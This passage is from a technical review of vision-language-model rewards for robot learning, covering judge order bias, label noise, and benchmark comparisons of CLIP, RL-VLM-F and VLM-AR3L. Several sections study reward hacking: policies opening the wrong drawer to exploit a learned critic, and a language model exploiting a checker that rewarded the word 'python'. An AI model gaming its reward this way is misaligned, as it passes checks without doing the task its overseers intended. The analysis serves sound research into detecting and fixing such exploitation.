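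One remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and drop the pairs with contradictory answers, though this doubles the number of queries. The counts allow a rough estimate of how well this would have worked. To answer consistently, the model must choose the first image in one of the two orders. On the window task, Ovis2 chose the first image only 639 times, so at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs got consistent answers. Every contradictory pair contributes one right and one wrong answer, so the accuracy above 50% must come from the consistent pairs. To reach 54.7% overall, at least 90% of the consistent pairs must have been right.

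By the same calculation, fewer than 40% of the consistent verdicts for the drawer task were right. Dropping contradictory verdicts would have left a small set of labels for each task, good for the window but mostly wrong for the drawer. Some of the drawer errors may have occurred because the prompt left out the rule about the gripper.

Tests outside robotics also found order effects in stronger models. *EditReward* (2025), on image editing, reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 55.28% of the time when the better image was always on the left and 50.16% when it was always on the right. In *AesRM* (2026), a general model for comparing videos changed its preference when the videos were swapped in 29.89% of pairs on one benchmark and 10.44% on another. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o changed both its answer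 and its explanation when the images were rearranged.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when language models judge text, order bias is strongest if the two answers are close in quality. If the same is true for images, order bias could explain part of the low accuracy on pairs with small differences in progress. The two-way check in *VLM-AR3L* doesn't address order bias directly, because it swaps the inputs of the small comparison network, not those of the vision-language model.

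### Random errors weaken the reward

What wrong labels do to the reward depends on whether they are scattered or consistent. Suppose that one image is better than another and each label for such a pair is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The average loss is lowest when P, the Bradley-Terry probability that the better image wins, matches the share of labels that favour it, here 1 − ε. The fitted difference in reward is then

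$$r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The last column below shows how often a majority of 11 such labels would be wrong, which roughly indicates how many labels the program needs.

| Share of wrong labels | Fitted reward difference | Majority of 11 labels is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.03% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 8% |
| 45% | 0.20 | 37% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
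| 93% | −2.59 | almost always |

When fewer than 50% of the labels are wrong, the better image still gets the higher reward. The errors shrink the difference between the two rewards, so the program needs more labels to find it, but the agent still has the right goal. RL-VLM-F can't represent the first value exactly because its rewards differ by at most 2. The last row corresponds to CLIP's answers on the drawer task, where more labels would only make the wrong order more certain.

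Order bias acts like random error if the program puts the images in random order. A model that chose the second image in 80% of pairs regardless of their content, and the correct image in the other 20%, would be wrong on 40% of pairs. The fitted reward difference would be 0.41, which is small but in the right direction.

The shaping study tested random errors in a door-opening task by replacing the vision-language model with computed labels and flipping a fixed share of them. Across 20 runs at each accuracy level, agents generally learned faster as accuracy rose, and the labels clearly helped when at least 60% were correct. When most labels were wrong, agents learned slowly at first, but they still learned the task even when every label was wrong, because potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. In RL-VLM-F, the learned reward is the only reward, so an agent trained on labels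 that were all wrong would learn to keep the door shut.

Wrong labels do relatively little harm when they are spread randomly over all pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) flipped labels for reward models that compare text, so its results apply to images only by analogy. Flipping 30% of the labels did little damage when the flips fell on the clearest pairs, but nearly destroyed the signal when they fell on the closest ones. Vision-language models make most of their errors on close pairs, so "70% accurate" may overstate how useful their labels are. Wu also found that flipping 10% of labels at random lowered the reward model's accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for a routine check to detect.

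### Losses designed for noisy labels

Luu and colleagues used mean absolute error to limit the influence of wrong ratings. For image pairs, the loss is 1 − P if the label is right and P if it is wrong, which gives an average of

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-P) + \varepsilon P = (1-\varepsilon) - (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

If fewer than half the labels are wrong, a higher P always lowers this average, so the reward difference grows to the network's limit instead of settling at 0.85 when 30% of the labels are wrong. If more than half are wrong, the loss favours the wrong image just as strongly. This kind of loss can therefore help with scattered errors but not with a mistake that the model makes every time.

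In practice, mean absolute error made no noticeable difference on any of four Meta-World tasks in the shaping study. The team suggests this may be because Ovis2's errors were not random, since it tended to prefer the second image. The test covered only one model with weak labels, so it doesn't show whether such a loss would help with a judge that is right 80% of the time.

### Consistent errors give the policy a target

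Suppose the instruction is to open the middle drawer, and the vision-language model always prefers an image with the upper drawer open, even to an image of success, but labels every other pair correctly. If 2% of the stored images show the upper drawer open, only 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of random pairs contain exactly one such image, so label accuracy is at least 96%. The reward model still learns to give these images its highest reward, and the agent, which maximises that reward, learns to open the upper drawer. Once half the stored images show the upper drawer open, half of all pairs contain exactly one such image, and label accuracy can be as low as 50%.

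An accuracy figure measured before training can mislead because it covers images from the early policy, while the trained policy produces more of whatever the reward model overrates. Random errors don't have this effect because no particular behaviour triggers them.

A model can make consistent errors in judging the images or in interpreting the instruction. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that only held a toy monkey above a towel when the task was to put it on the towel. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that reward models can give contradictory rewards to the same robot attempt when someone rephrases the instruction. If a user trains with only one wording, the errors specific to that wording stay the same throughout training.

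Research on language models supports the distinction between random and exploitable errors, though only by analogy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies in which an automatic checker rewards a model's answers. In one study, a model still scored 72.02% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.85% without flips. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when training without the error. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

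### A reward that rises without success

In the Meta-World task Assemble-Nut, a robot arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained agents using only a vision-language model's yes-or-no labels for whether the task was complete. The reward rose during training, but in five runs the agents never completed the task. The model often labelled the task complete too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut, so the agents had no incentive to finish.

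Their remedy, Demo2Reward, uses three to ten demonstrations to improve the instruction before training begins. The program cuts each demonstration off at every step, which produces many clips of unfinished attempts and a few of finished ones. A second vision-language model sees some of the first model's mistakes and rewrites the instruction. The program keeps the new version if it raises

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

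where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished ones that it correctly accepts.

The small weight makes false alarms the main concern, but it also means that an instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00, almost as high as a perfect one at 1.01. Because the search can settle on such an instruction, the method repeats it from several starting points and keeps the best result. Agents trained with the improved instructions did better than agents trained with other vision-language rewards across a range of simulated tasks, and the method also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. However, all the unfinished clips come from attempts that were going well, so they don't show the model mistakes that only a learning agent makes, such as using the wrong object.

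### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied that mistake in October 2026. A simulated robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model trained to judge robot attempts, which receives eight frames and the instruction and estimates the probability of success. The policy had already learned the task to some extent, succeeding in 17.2% of attempts and opening the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows the change after further training, in percentage points:

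| Reward during training | Success | Opened the wrong drawer and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-drawer failures both became more common in all five Robometer runs. Someone watching only the success rate would have concluded that training was going well. The policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm without further training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained with Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's measure.

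Robometer also did well on the usual test, which measures how often a random success scores higher than a random failure. On the starting policy's attempts, the figure was 85.0% across all failures but only 53.9%, barely better than chance, for wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is, and most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. A rare but serious weakness therefore hardly affects the average.

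The policy learned this mistake even though Robometer did not prefer it to success. Luo and colleagues explain why with a standard result for training that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best policy under such a penalty produces an attempt *x* with probability

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy, *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. To illustrate, suppose that successes score 0.8, wrong-drawer failures 0.7 and other failures 0.1:

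| Outcome | Start | Strong penalty (β = 0.5) | Weak penalty (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 37% | 90% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Other failure | 69% | 37% | 0% |

With a strong penalty, the policy comes to open the wrong drawer more often, because doing so scores well above most of the attempts it replaces. With a weak penalty, the policy eventually favors success, which scores slightly higher than opening the wrong drawer. If the two outcomes scored the same, more training would not make the policy favor success, and if the wrong drawer scored higher, the policy would end up opening it instead.

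Luo and colleagues applied this rule to a second task, stacking a red cube when another cube was also within reach. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced stacking the right one. Before training, they predicted for each of three arrangements whether this mistake would become more common. It rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement where they had predicted an increase and did not rise in the other two.

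Anyone who can sort a sample of the starting policy's attempts by outcome can run the same check. If a kind of failure has a higher average reward than the attempts it could replace, training is likely to make it more common. A person or a simulator has to label the sample, and the check can only find failures that the starting policy already produces.

To repair the reward, the team re-rendered each attempt with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position, then scored the new frames with Robometer. The upper drawer no longer appeared open in these frames. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. However, the re-rendering also hides side effects from the reward model. If the arm knocked over a vase that the instruction didn't mention, the vase would be upright in the frames that Robometer scored.

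### How exploitation differs between methods

When the reward is the cosine similarity between an image and a caption, the agent optimises the encoder's score directly. It can raise that score without completing the task, for example by moving the gripper to its final pose while the door is still shut. The encoder stays fixed, so training does not correct this error. Similarity to a goal image or video has the same weakness, and it also rewards the agent for copying accidental details of the example, such as a cup or a twirl of the wrist. Using a different example can remove these details, but only after someone notices the problem.

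With image pairs, either the vision-language model or the small reward network can be wrong. The network may overrate images unlike any it was trained on, even if the vision-language model would judge them correctly. RL-VLM-F can correct this because it keeps labelling images from the agent's recent attempts, but the correction may be slow. If the store keeps every image, the latest 4,000 make up only 0.4% of it after a million steps, so a labelling session of 40 random pairs contains on average 0.32 of them. If the agent continues the new behaviour for another 100,000 steps, the average rises to about seven images per session. Sampling recent images more often would speed up the correction.

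The other source is the vision-language model itself, and new labels from it repeat the mistake. If it labels images with the upper drawer open as better, each new pair strengthens the reward for opening that drawer. When a robot hand fooled OpenAI's human evaluators by hovering in front of the camera, OpenAI added depth cues to the picture rather than collecting more comparisons of the same kind. Similar fixes for an image-pair method could include adding a second camera, naming the drawer more clearly in the prompt, or having a person label some pairs of wrong-drawer and middle-drawer images.

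There is less direct evidence of exploitation for image pairs than for models that score attempts. In the shaping study, adding RL-VLM-F's reward to the true reward led to worse policies on three tasks. The team attributes this to labelling errors that created wrong incentives, but did not identify which images the policies had exploited.

The clearest cases also don't test whether fresh labels help, because Luo and colleagues kept their reward models frozen and Gumbsch and colleagues fixed the instruction before training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of language models in which a checker rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained to answer questions about images can also raise their reward without a matching improvement on the true measure. Rewards based on keywords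 created new shortcuts, while rewards that checked the meaning of the evidence reduced them. These models produce text instead of robot movements, so the results suggest what to test in robots but don't show how often the problem occurs there.

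## How the specifications compare on the same tasks

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared RL-VLM-F with other automatic rewards on seven simulated tasks: CartPole, three Meta-World tasks (Open Drawer, Soccer and Sweep Into), and three tasks from SoftGym, a simulator for soft materials and liquids (Fold Cloth, Straighten Rope and Pass Water). Every agent learned with the same algorithm and settings, over five seeds, and only the reward differed.

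| Reward | Source of the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | A generative model's choices between two images | Best automatic reward on all seven tasks |
| VLM Score | The same model's scores for single images | Behind RL-VLM-F on all seven |
| CLIP Score | Similarity between image and caption | Solved only CartPole |
| BLIP-2 Score | The same, with the newer image-text model BLIP-2 | Solved only CartPole |
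| RoboCLIP, text version | Similarity between a video of the attempt and a caption | Poor on the three Meta-World tasks, not run on the others |
| Ground-truth preferences | Labels computed from the benchmark's own reward | Matched by RL-VLM-F on five tasks, worse on Sweep Into, better on Fold Cloth |

The measure was the success rate on the Meta-World tasks and the return on the other four. On the SoftGym tasks, the differences in return are visible in the agents' final states. RL-VLM-F's agent and the one trained on ground-truth preferences straightened the rope fully, while agents with other automatic rewards did not. RL-VLM-F's agent also brought the water to the target without spilling any, while agents with other automatic rewards either left the container where it was or spilled a lot.

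Wang and colleagues also trained agents directly on the benchmarks' hand-written rewards, and RL-VLM-F reached about the same final performance on most tasks. On short tasks like these, a sentence describing the task and a camera image could therefore replace an expert-written reward.

### Sweep Into

On Sweep Into, the agents trained on Gemini's labels did better than those trained on ground-truth labels. The ground-truth labels should have been an upper limit for RL-VLM-F, because they contain no labelling errors. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is the benchmark's reward, which is higher when the arm grasps the cube, even though pushing it is enough.

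The reward as listed in *VLM-AR3L* shows how this could make the labels misleading. Holding the cube earns 2 points, having it in the hole earns 6, and meeting the success test earns 10. An image of the arm holding the cube far from the hole therefore scores higher than an image of a loose cube just outside the hole. The instruction given to Gemini was to minimise the distance between the cube and the hole, which favours the loose cube.

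This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by removing the grasping term and recomputing the labels. Converting the numeric rewards into labels may also be partly responsible. Success is worth five times as many points as a grasp, but a label records only which image is "better", so the reward model never learns the size of the difference. When *VLM-AR3L* trained agents directly on the numeric rewards, the agents reached 100% success on Sweep Into at their best checkpoints.

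The wording of the goal also helped. Meta-World counts an attempt as successful when the cube is within a set distance of the hole, so an instruction to minimise that distance nearly describes the success test. The result shows that a well-chosen sentence can outperform a reward with an unnecessary term, but it is weak evidence that a vision-language model understands the task better than the benchmark's designers did.

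### A second comparison, from 2026

*VLM-AR3L* repeated the comparison on six of the seven tasks, leaving out Fold Cloth, and added four tasks in the video game Minecraft. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied the labels. The table gives success rates over three seeds, with five test episodes at each run's best checkpoint. The last column is for agents trained on a hand-written reward that gives credit for intermediate steps.

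| Task | CLIP | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Straighten Rope | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pass Water | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Soccer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sweep Into | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open Drawer | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Combat Spider (Minecraft) | 59% | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| Milk Cow (Minecraft) | 37% | 50% | 95% | 38% |
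| Shear Sheep (Minecraft) | 40% | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt Cow (Minecraft) | 2% | 29% | 52% | 58% |

CLIP's 67% on Sweep Into and 33% on Open Drawer each come with a spread of 0.47. This is the standard deviation of three results when two are 1 and one is 0, or two are 0 and one is 1, although the paper calls it a standard error. So CLIP probably solved Sweep Into in two of three runs and Open Drawer in one. A different result in one run would have changed either figure by 33 percentage points.

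RL-VLM-F did much worse in Minecraft than on the control tasks. The paper attributes this to scoring each image on its own, which becomes unreliable when the agent keeps encountering new scenes. The two settings also differed in other ways. For example, the control policies received exact positions from the simulator, while the Minecraft policies saw only a first-person image. The hand-written reward also did poorly in Minecraft, and it did worse than RL-VLM-F on Milk Cow.

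VLM-AR3L's own results partly support the paper's explanation. The method used the same judge and the same kind of policy as RL-VLM-F but added the comparison with an earlier image, and it scored higher on all four Minecraft tasks. But RL-VLM-F's results varied so much between runs that the size of the advantage is uncertain with only three seeds.

### Why the two studies disagree about CLIP

In the 2024 study, CLIP solved only CartPole. In the 2026 study, it also solved Straighten Rope and Soccer, and sometimes Sweep Into. The captions can't be the cause of this difference, because both studies used the same ones on all six shared tasks.

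The most likely cause is that the studies measured success differently. Wang and colleagues plotted performance throughout training, whereas the 2026 table reports only the best checkpoint. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its attempts throughout training. At any one checkpoint, it has a 3% chance of succeeding in all five test episodes. With 100 checkpoints and independent tests, there is a 96% chance that at least one checkpoint gets a perfect score. The text of *VLM-AR3L* describes CLIP as struggling on tasks more complex than CartPole, despite the two perfect scores.

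The accuracy of the rewards supports the same conclusion. CLIP picked the better of two images 56% of the time on Soccer and 54% on Straighten Rope, barely better than chance. On Open Drawer it was right only 7% of the time, because its similarity score fell as the drawer opened. One run in three still succeeded, but that agent is unlikely to have learned to open the drawer from CLIP's rewards.

Results were similar with Phi-3.5, a small open model, as the judge. Its labels were 54% accurate on Open Drawer and 52% on Soccer, but the VLM-AR3L agents trained on them succeeded 100% of the time on both tasks. Venkataraman and colleagues saw something comparable when they trained policies on recordings of random movements. They took labels computed from the ground-truth reward and flipped each one with a probability of 50%, which removes all the information. Policies trained on these labels still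 opened the drawer 51% of the time, compared with 99% when a quarter of the labels were flipped.

A high success rate on Open Drawer or Soccer is therefore weak evidence of a good reward, especially when measured at the best checkpoint. Pass Water is more informative because CLIP failed in all three runs and RL-VLM-F succeeded in all three.

Some differences remain that could also have helped CLIP:

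- For Straighten Rope, the 2026 study counted a success once the ends of the rope were more than 95% of its length apart. Wang and colleagues used the return and looked at the final pictures, so an almost straight rope could count as a success in one study and a failure in the other.
- *VLM-AR3L* used a CLIP model with 430 million parameters. Wang and colleagues did not say which one they used, and size had decided whether the humanoid learned to kneel.
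- The camera or the look of the scene may have differed, and both had large effects in the earlier CLIP experiments.

The same caution applies to RL-VLM-F's six perfect scores. Its program also collected 50 pairs every 1,000 steps, five times the rate that Wang and colleagues used on the Meta-World tasks.

Together, the two studies still support using image pairs over caption similarity, but they don't establish that CLIP fails on every task harder than CartPole. Plotting final and best-checkpoint success for the same agents would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

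### Were the comparisons fair?

Each method in the 2024 comparison received its own wording of the task, as these two examples show:

| Task | RL-VLM-F and VLM Score | CLIP and BLIP-2 | RoboCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer | to open the drawer | The drawer is opened. | robot opening green drawer |
| Soccer | to move the soccer ball into the goal | The soccer ball is in the goal. | robot pushing the soccer ball into the goal |

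Different wordings are reasonable, since a contrastive model needs a caption and a generative model needs a goal. But for Sweep Into, RL-VLM-F's goal of minimising a distance could also help the model rank two failures. By 2026, goals for other tasks offered the same advantage. *VLM-AR3L* instructed the model to minimise the distance between ball and goal in Soccer and to maximise the opening of the drawer, while CLIP's captions did not change.

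RoboCLIP was at a larger disadvantage. Its best-known results come from demonstration videos, but Wang and colleagues gave it only a caption because their method assumes that no demonstration exists. The comparison is a fair test of RoboCLIP with a caption, but it doesn't measure how well RoboCLIP would do with a video.

They add that the original RoboCLIP paper also found the text version weaker. The evidence is thin, because the only direct comparison was the drawer-closing test with an edited video vector. Sontakke and colleagues also intended the reward mainly for a first stage of training, before further training on the true reward or a robot demonstration.

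Later studies have continued to rely on the text version of RoboCLIP. *VLM-AR3L* left RoboCLIP out, citing its poor results in the 2024 comparison. *MVR* (2026), which derives rewards from videos taken from several viewpoints, included RoboCLIP but again ran it from text, and replaced the original video model with a newer one. Neither study tested a demonstration video as a reward, though readers could easily conclude from these comparisons that such videos make poor rewards.

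*VLP* instead compares the methods by training policies on recordings of five Meta-World tasks. Policies averaged 53.4% success with RoboCLIP, 53.6% with preference labels derived from CLIP's scores, and 71.0% with labels from VLP's specially trained judge. RoboCLIP did about as well as CLIP here, but a policy can do fairly well under any reward by copying good recordings, so these scores are weaker evidence about the rewards than results from agents that start from scratch.

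All the policies in the 2024 comparison also received exact positions from the simulator, including the goal's. This doesn't obviously favour any one reward, but it makes every task easier than it would be for a robot with only a camera. The results rank the rewards under these conditions and probably overstate how well the full system would work outside a simulator.

### Demonstrations and image pairs on equal terms

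No study published by October 2026 appears to compare a reward based on a demonstration video with image-pair feedback while giving each method the input it was designed for. The closest is the offline study by Venkataraman and colleagues, which ran several imitation methods on the same recordings as RL-VLM-F. Behavioural cloning and Diffusion Policy, a stronger method of the same kind, copy the recorded actions. GAIL learns a reward from them. These are the average success rates over three seeds:

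| Task and source of the recordings | Behavioural cloning | Diffusion Policy | GAIL | Image-pair feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer, random policy | 4% | 8% | 3% | 91% |
| Open Drawer, half-trained policy | 88% | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Open Drawer, fully trained policy | 100% | 100% | 7% | 99% |
| Soccer, random policy | 11% | 13% | 1% | 23% |
| Soccer, half-trained policy | 20% | 10% | 0% | 15% |
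| Soccer, fully trained policy | 41% | 49% | 4% | 42% |

With expert recordings, imitation worked as well as image-pair feedback and needed no vision-language model. Image-pair feedback did clearly better with random recordings, as expected, since imitation depends on having good behaviour to copy. With mediocre recordings, imitation sometimes did better. On Straighten Rope, with recordings from a half-trained policy, Diffusion Policy had a return of 20.3 and GAIL 19.9, compared with 14.6 for image-pair feedback.

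These results help a user who already has recordings of the robot. None of the imitation methods can learn from a video without robot actions or states, so the results don't help someone choose between using a phone video of a person opening a drawer and describing the task in a sentence.

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (October 2026) moves towards a fairer design. It compares its own method, VLMeg, with five reward models on 12 Meta-World tasks and three tasks for a real robot arm. Some of these models judge a whole attempt, and others estimate the progress between two frames. One version of Robo-Dopamine, Tan and colleagues' frame-pair model, was fine-tuned on the same expert data that VLMeg uses, so neither has an advantage in data. However, the comparison does not include RL-VLM-F or rewards based on similarity to a demonstration, and its frame-pair models were trained on robot data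 to measure progress, rather than being general-purpose models that choose between images.

A direct test would train one group of agents with RoboCLIP rewards based on a video and another with RL-VLM-F rewards based on a sentence, using the same tasks, cameras and learning algorithm. It would also need to record how long people spent preparing each input.

### The manual work that remained

Wang and colleagues say that a user with a new environment only needs to supply a description of the goal. Their experiments needed several other decisions:

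- **The picture.** They hid the robot and moved the camera in the Meta-World scenes. On a real robot, a bad view can be costly. In the dressing experiment, Venkataraman and colleagues found that some camera angles led GPT-4o to overlook the robot's grip on the garment and assume the person was already dressed.
- **The starting position.** The gripper began close to the object. In Fold Cloth it already held a corner, and the policy only had to choose where to put it. In Straighten Rope, two grippers already held the ends.
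- **The possible movements.** The container in Pass Water could move only along a straight line.
- **The policy's input.** For the cloth, the policy received the positions of 64 points, selected from a grid of 1,600. Avoiding the need to track such points was one of the arguments for an image-based reward, but the policy still relied on the simulator to track them.
- **The model and the prompt.** The team used a different model for cloth and set different query schedules for different groups of tasks.

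The Minecraft tasks in *VLM-AR3L* involved similar help. The agent started in the same world each time, with the right equipment and with the spider or animal nearby. The team also chose each judge's prompt by measuring accuracy on labelled pairs, and labelling those pairs requires a ground-truth reward or a person.

Some of these decisions serve the same purpose as terms in a hand-written reward. Meta-World's reward for Open Drawer, as *VLM-AR3L* lists it, has two equally weighted parts, one for moving the gripper toward the handle and one for opening the drawer. If the gripper starts next to the handle, the agent needs the first part much less. RL-VLM-F can then succeed with a reward that depends only on the drawer, but someone had to set up the scene that way.

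### Do these methods remove reward engineering or move it?

Wang and colleagues aim to fully automate the work of writing a reward. Gumbsch and colleagues argue that improving a model's judgements with detailed prompts, such as the rules of a game or an explanation of its symbols, brings back the original bottleneck because someone has to write the prompts by hand. *Preference VLM* (2025) finds caption-similarity rewards too coarse for handling objects and calls fine-tuning with human feedback essential, which also brings back human labels.

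Whether labelling image pairs takes less work than writing a reward formula depends on the task. For the drawer, a simulator already records how far it is open, and a short formula can use that number. Moving the camera, hiding the robot and labelling up to 20,000 pairs is not obviously less work than writing that formula. For folding cloth, one sentence replaces a formula that would be difficult to write, and choosing the camera view and starting position is much easier than writing it.

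The remaining work also requires different skills. Someone who can't write reward code may be able to place a camera and describe a goal. The same camera may serve several tasks. To check the judge, a person could label 100 test pairs in five to eight minutes, at the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues reported.

However, mistakes are harder to find in a reward network than in a written formula. Wang and colleagues could read the reward for Sweep Into and notice the unnecessary grasping term, but a user has to discover that a network overrates the upper drawer from labelled examples or the agent's behaviour. The evidence suggests that these methods still require reward engineering, but replace writing a formula with choosing the wording, images and starting conditions, and that this saves the most effort where the formula would have been hard to write.

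The query times below also depend on the model. On a single graphics card, *VLM-AR3L* measured about 0.03 seconds per query for CLIP and 0.38 seconds for Phi-3.5. At that speed, Phi-3.5 would label 20,000 pairs in about two hours, compared with 20 hours at the rate Luu and colleagues reported for Gemini in 2025. However, Phi-3.5's labels were often less accurate.

| | Caption similarity | Goal image | Demonstration video | Image-pair feedback |
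|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the user supplies** | A sentence describing the finished state | A picture of the finished state, preferably in the robot's own scene | A video of the task, from the robot or a person | A sentence that also helps to rank unfinished attempts |
| **What the model must do well** | Give higher scores as the task advances | Recognise partial progress and ignore irrelevant details | Match the important movements across different bodies and scenes | Pick the better of two similar images, whichever comes first |
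| **Main cost** | Very little computing, but often changes to the scene | Preparing and photographing the result | Recording the video and encoding every attempt | Hundreds to thousands of queries for each task |
| **What it can express** | Visible end states that are easy to name | Exact positions and arrangements | Order, route and manner of movement | Visible goals and trade-offs that a sentence can describe |
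| **Typical failure** | Rewarding a pose that only resembles success | Rewarding a stray object or a copied arm position | Rewarding the demonstrator's habits | Learning a mistake that the judge makes consistently |
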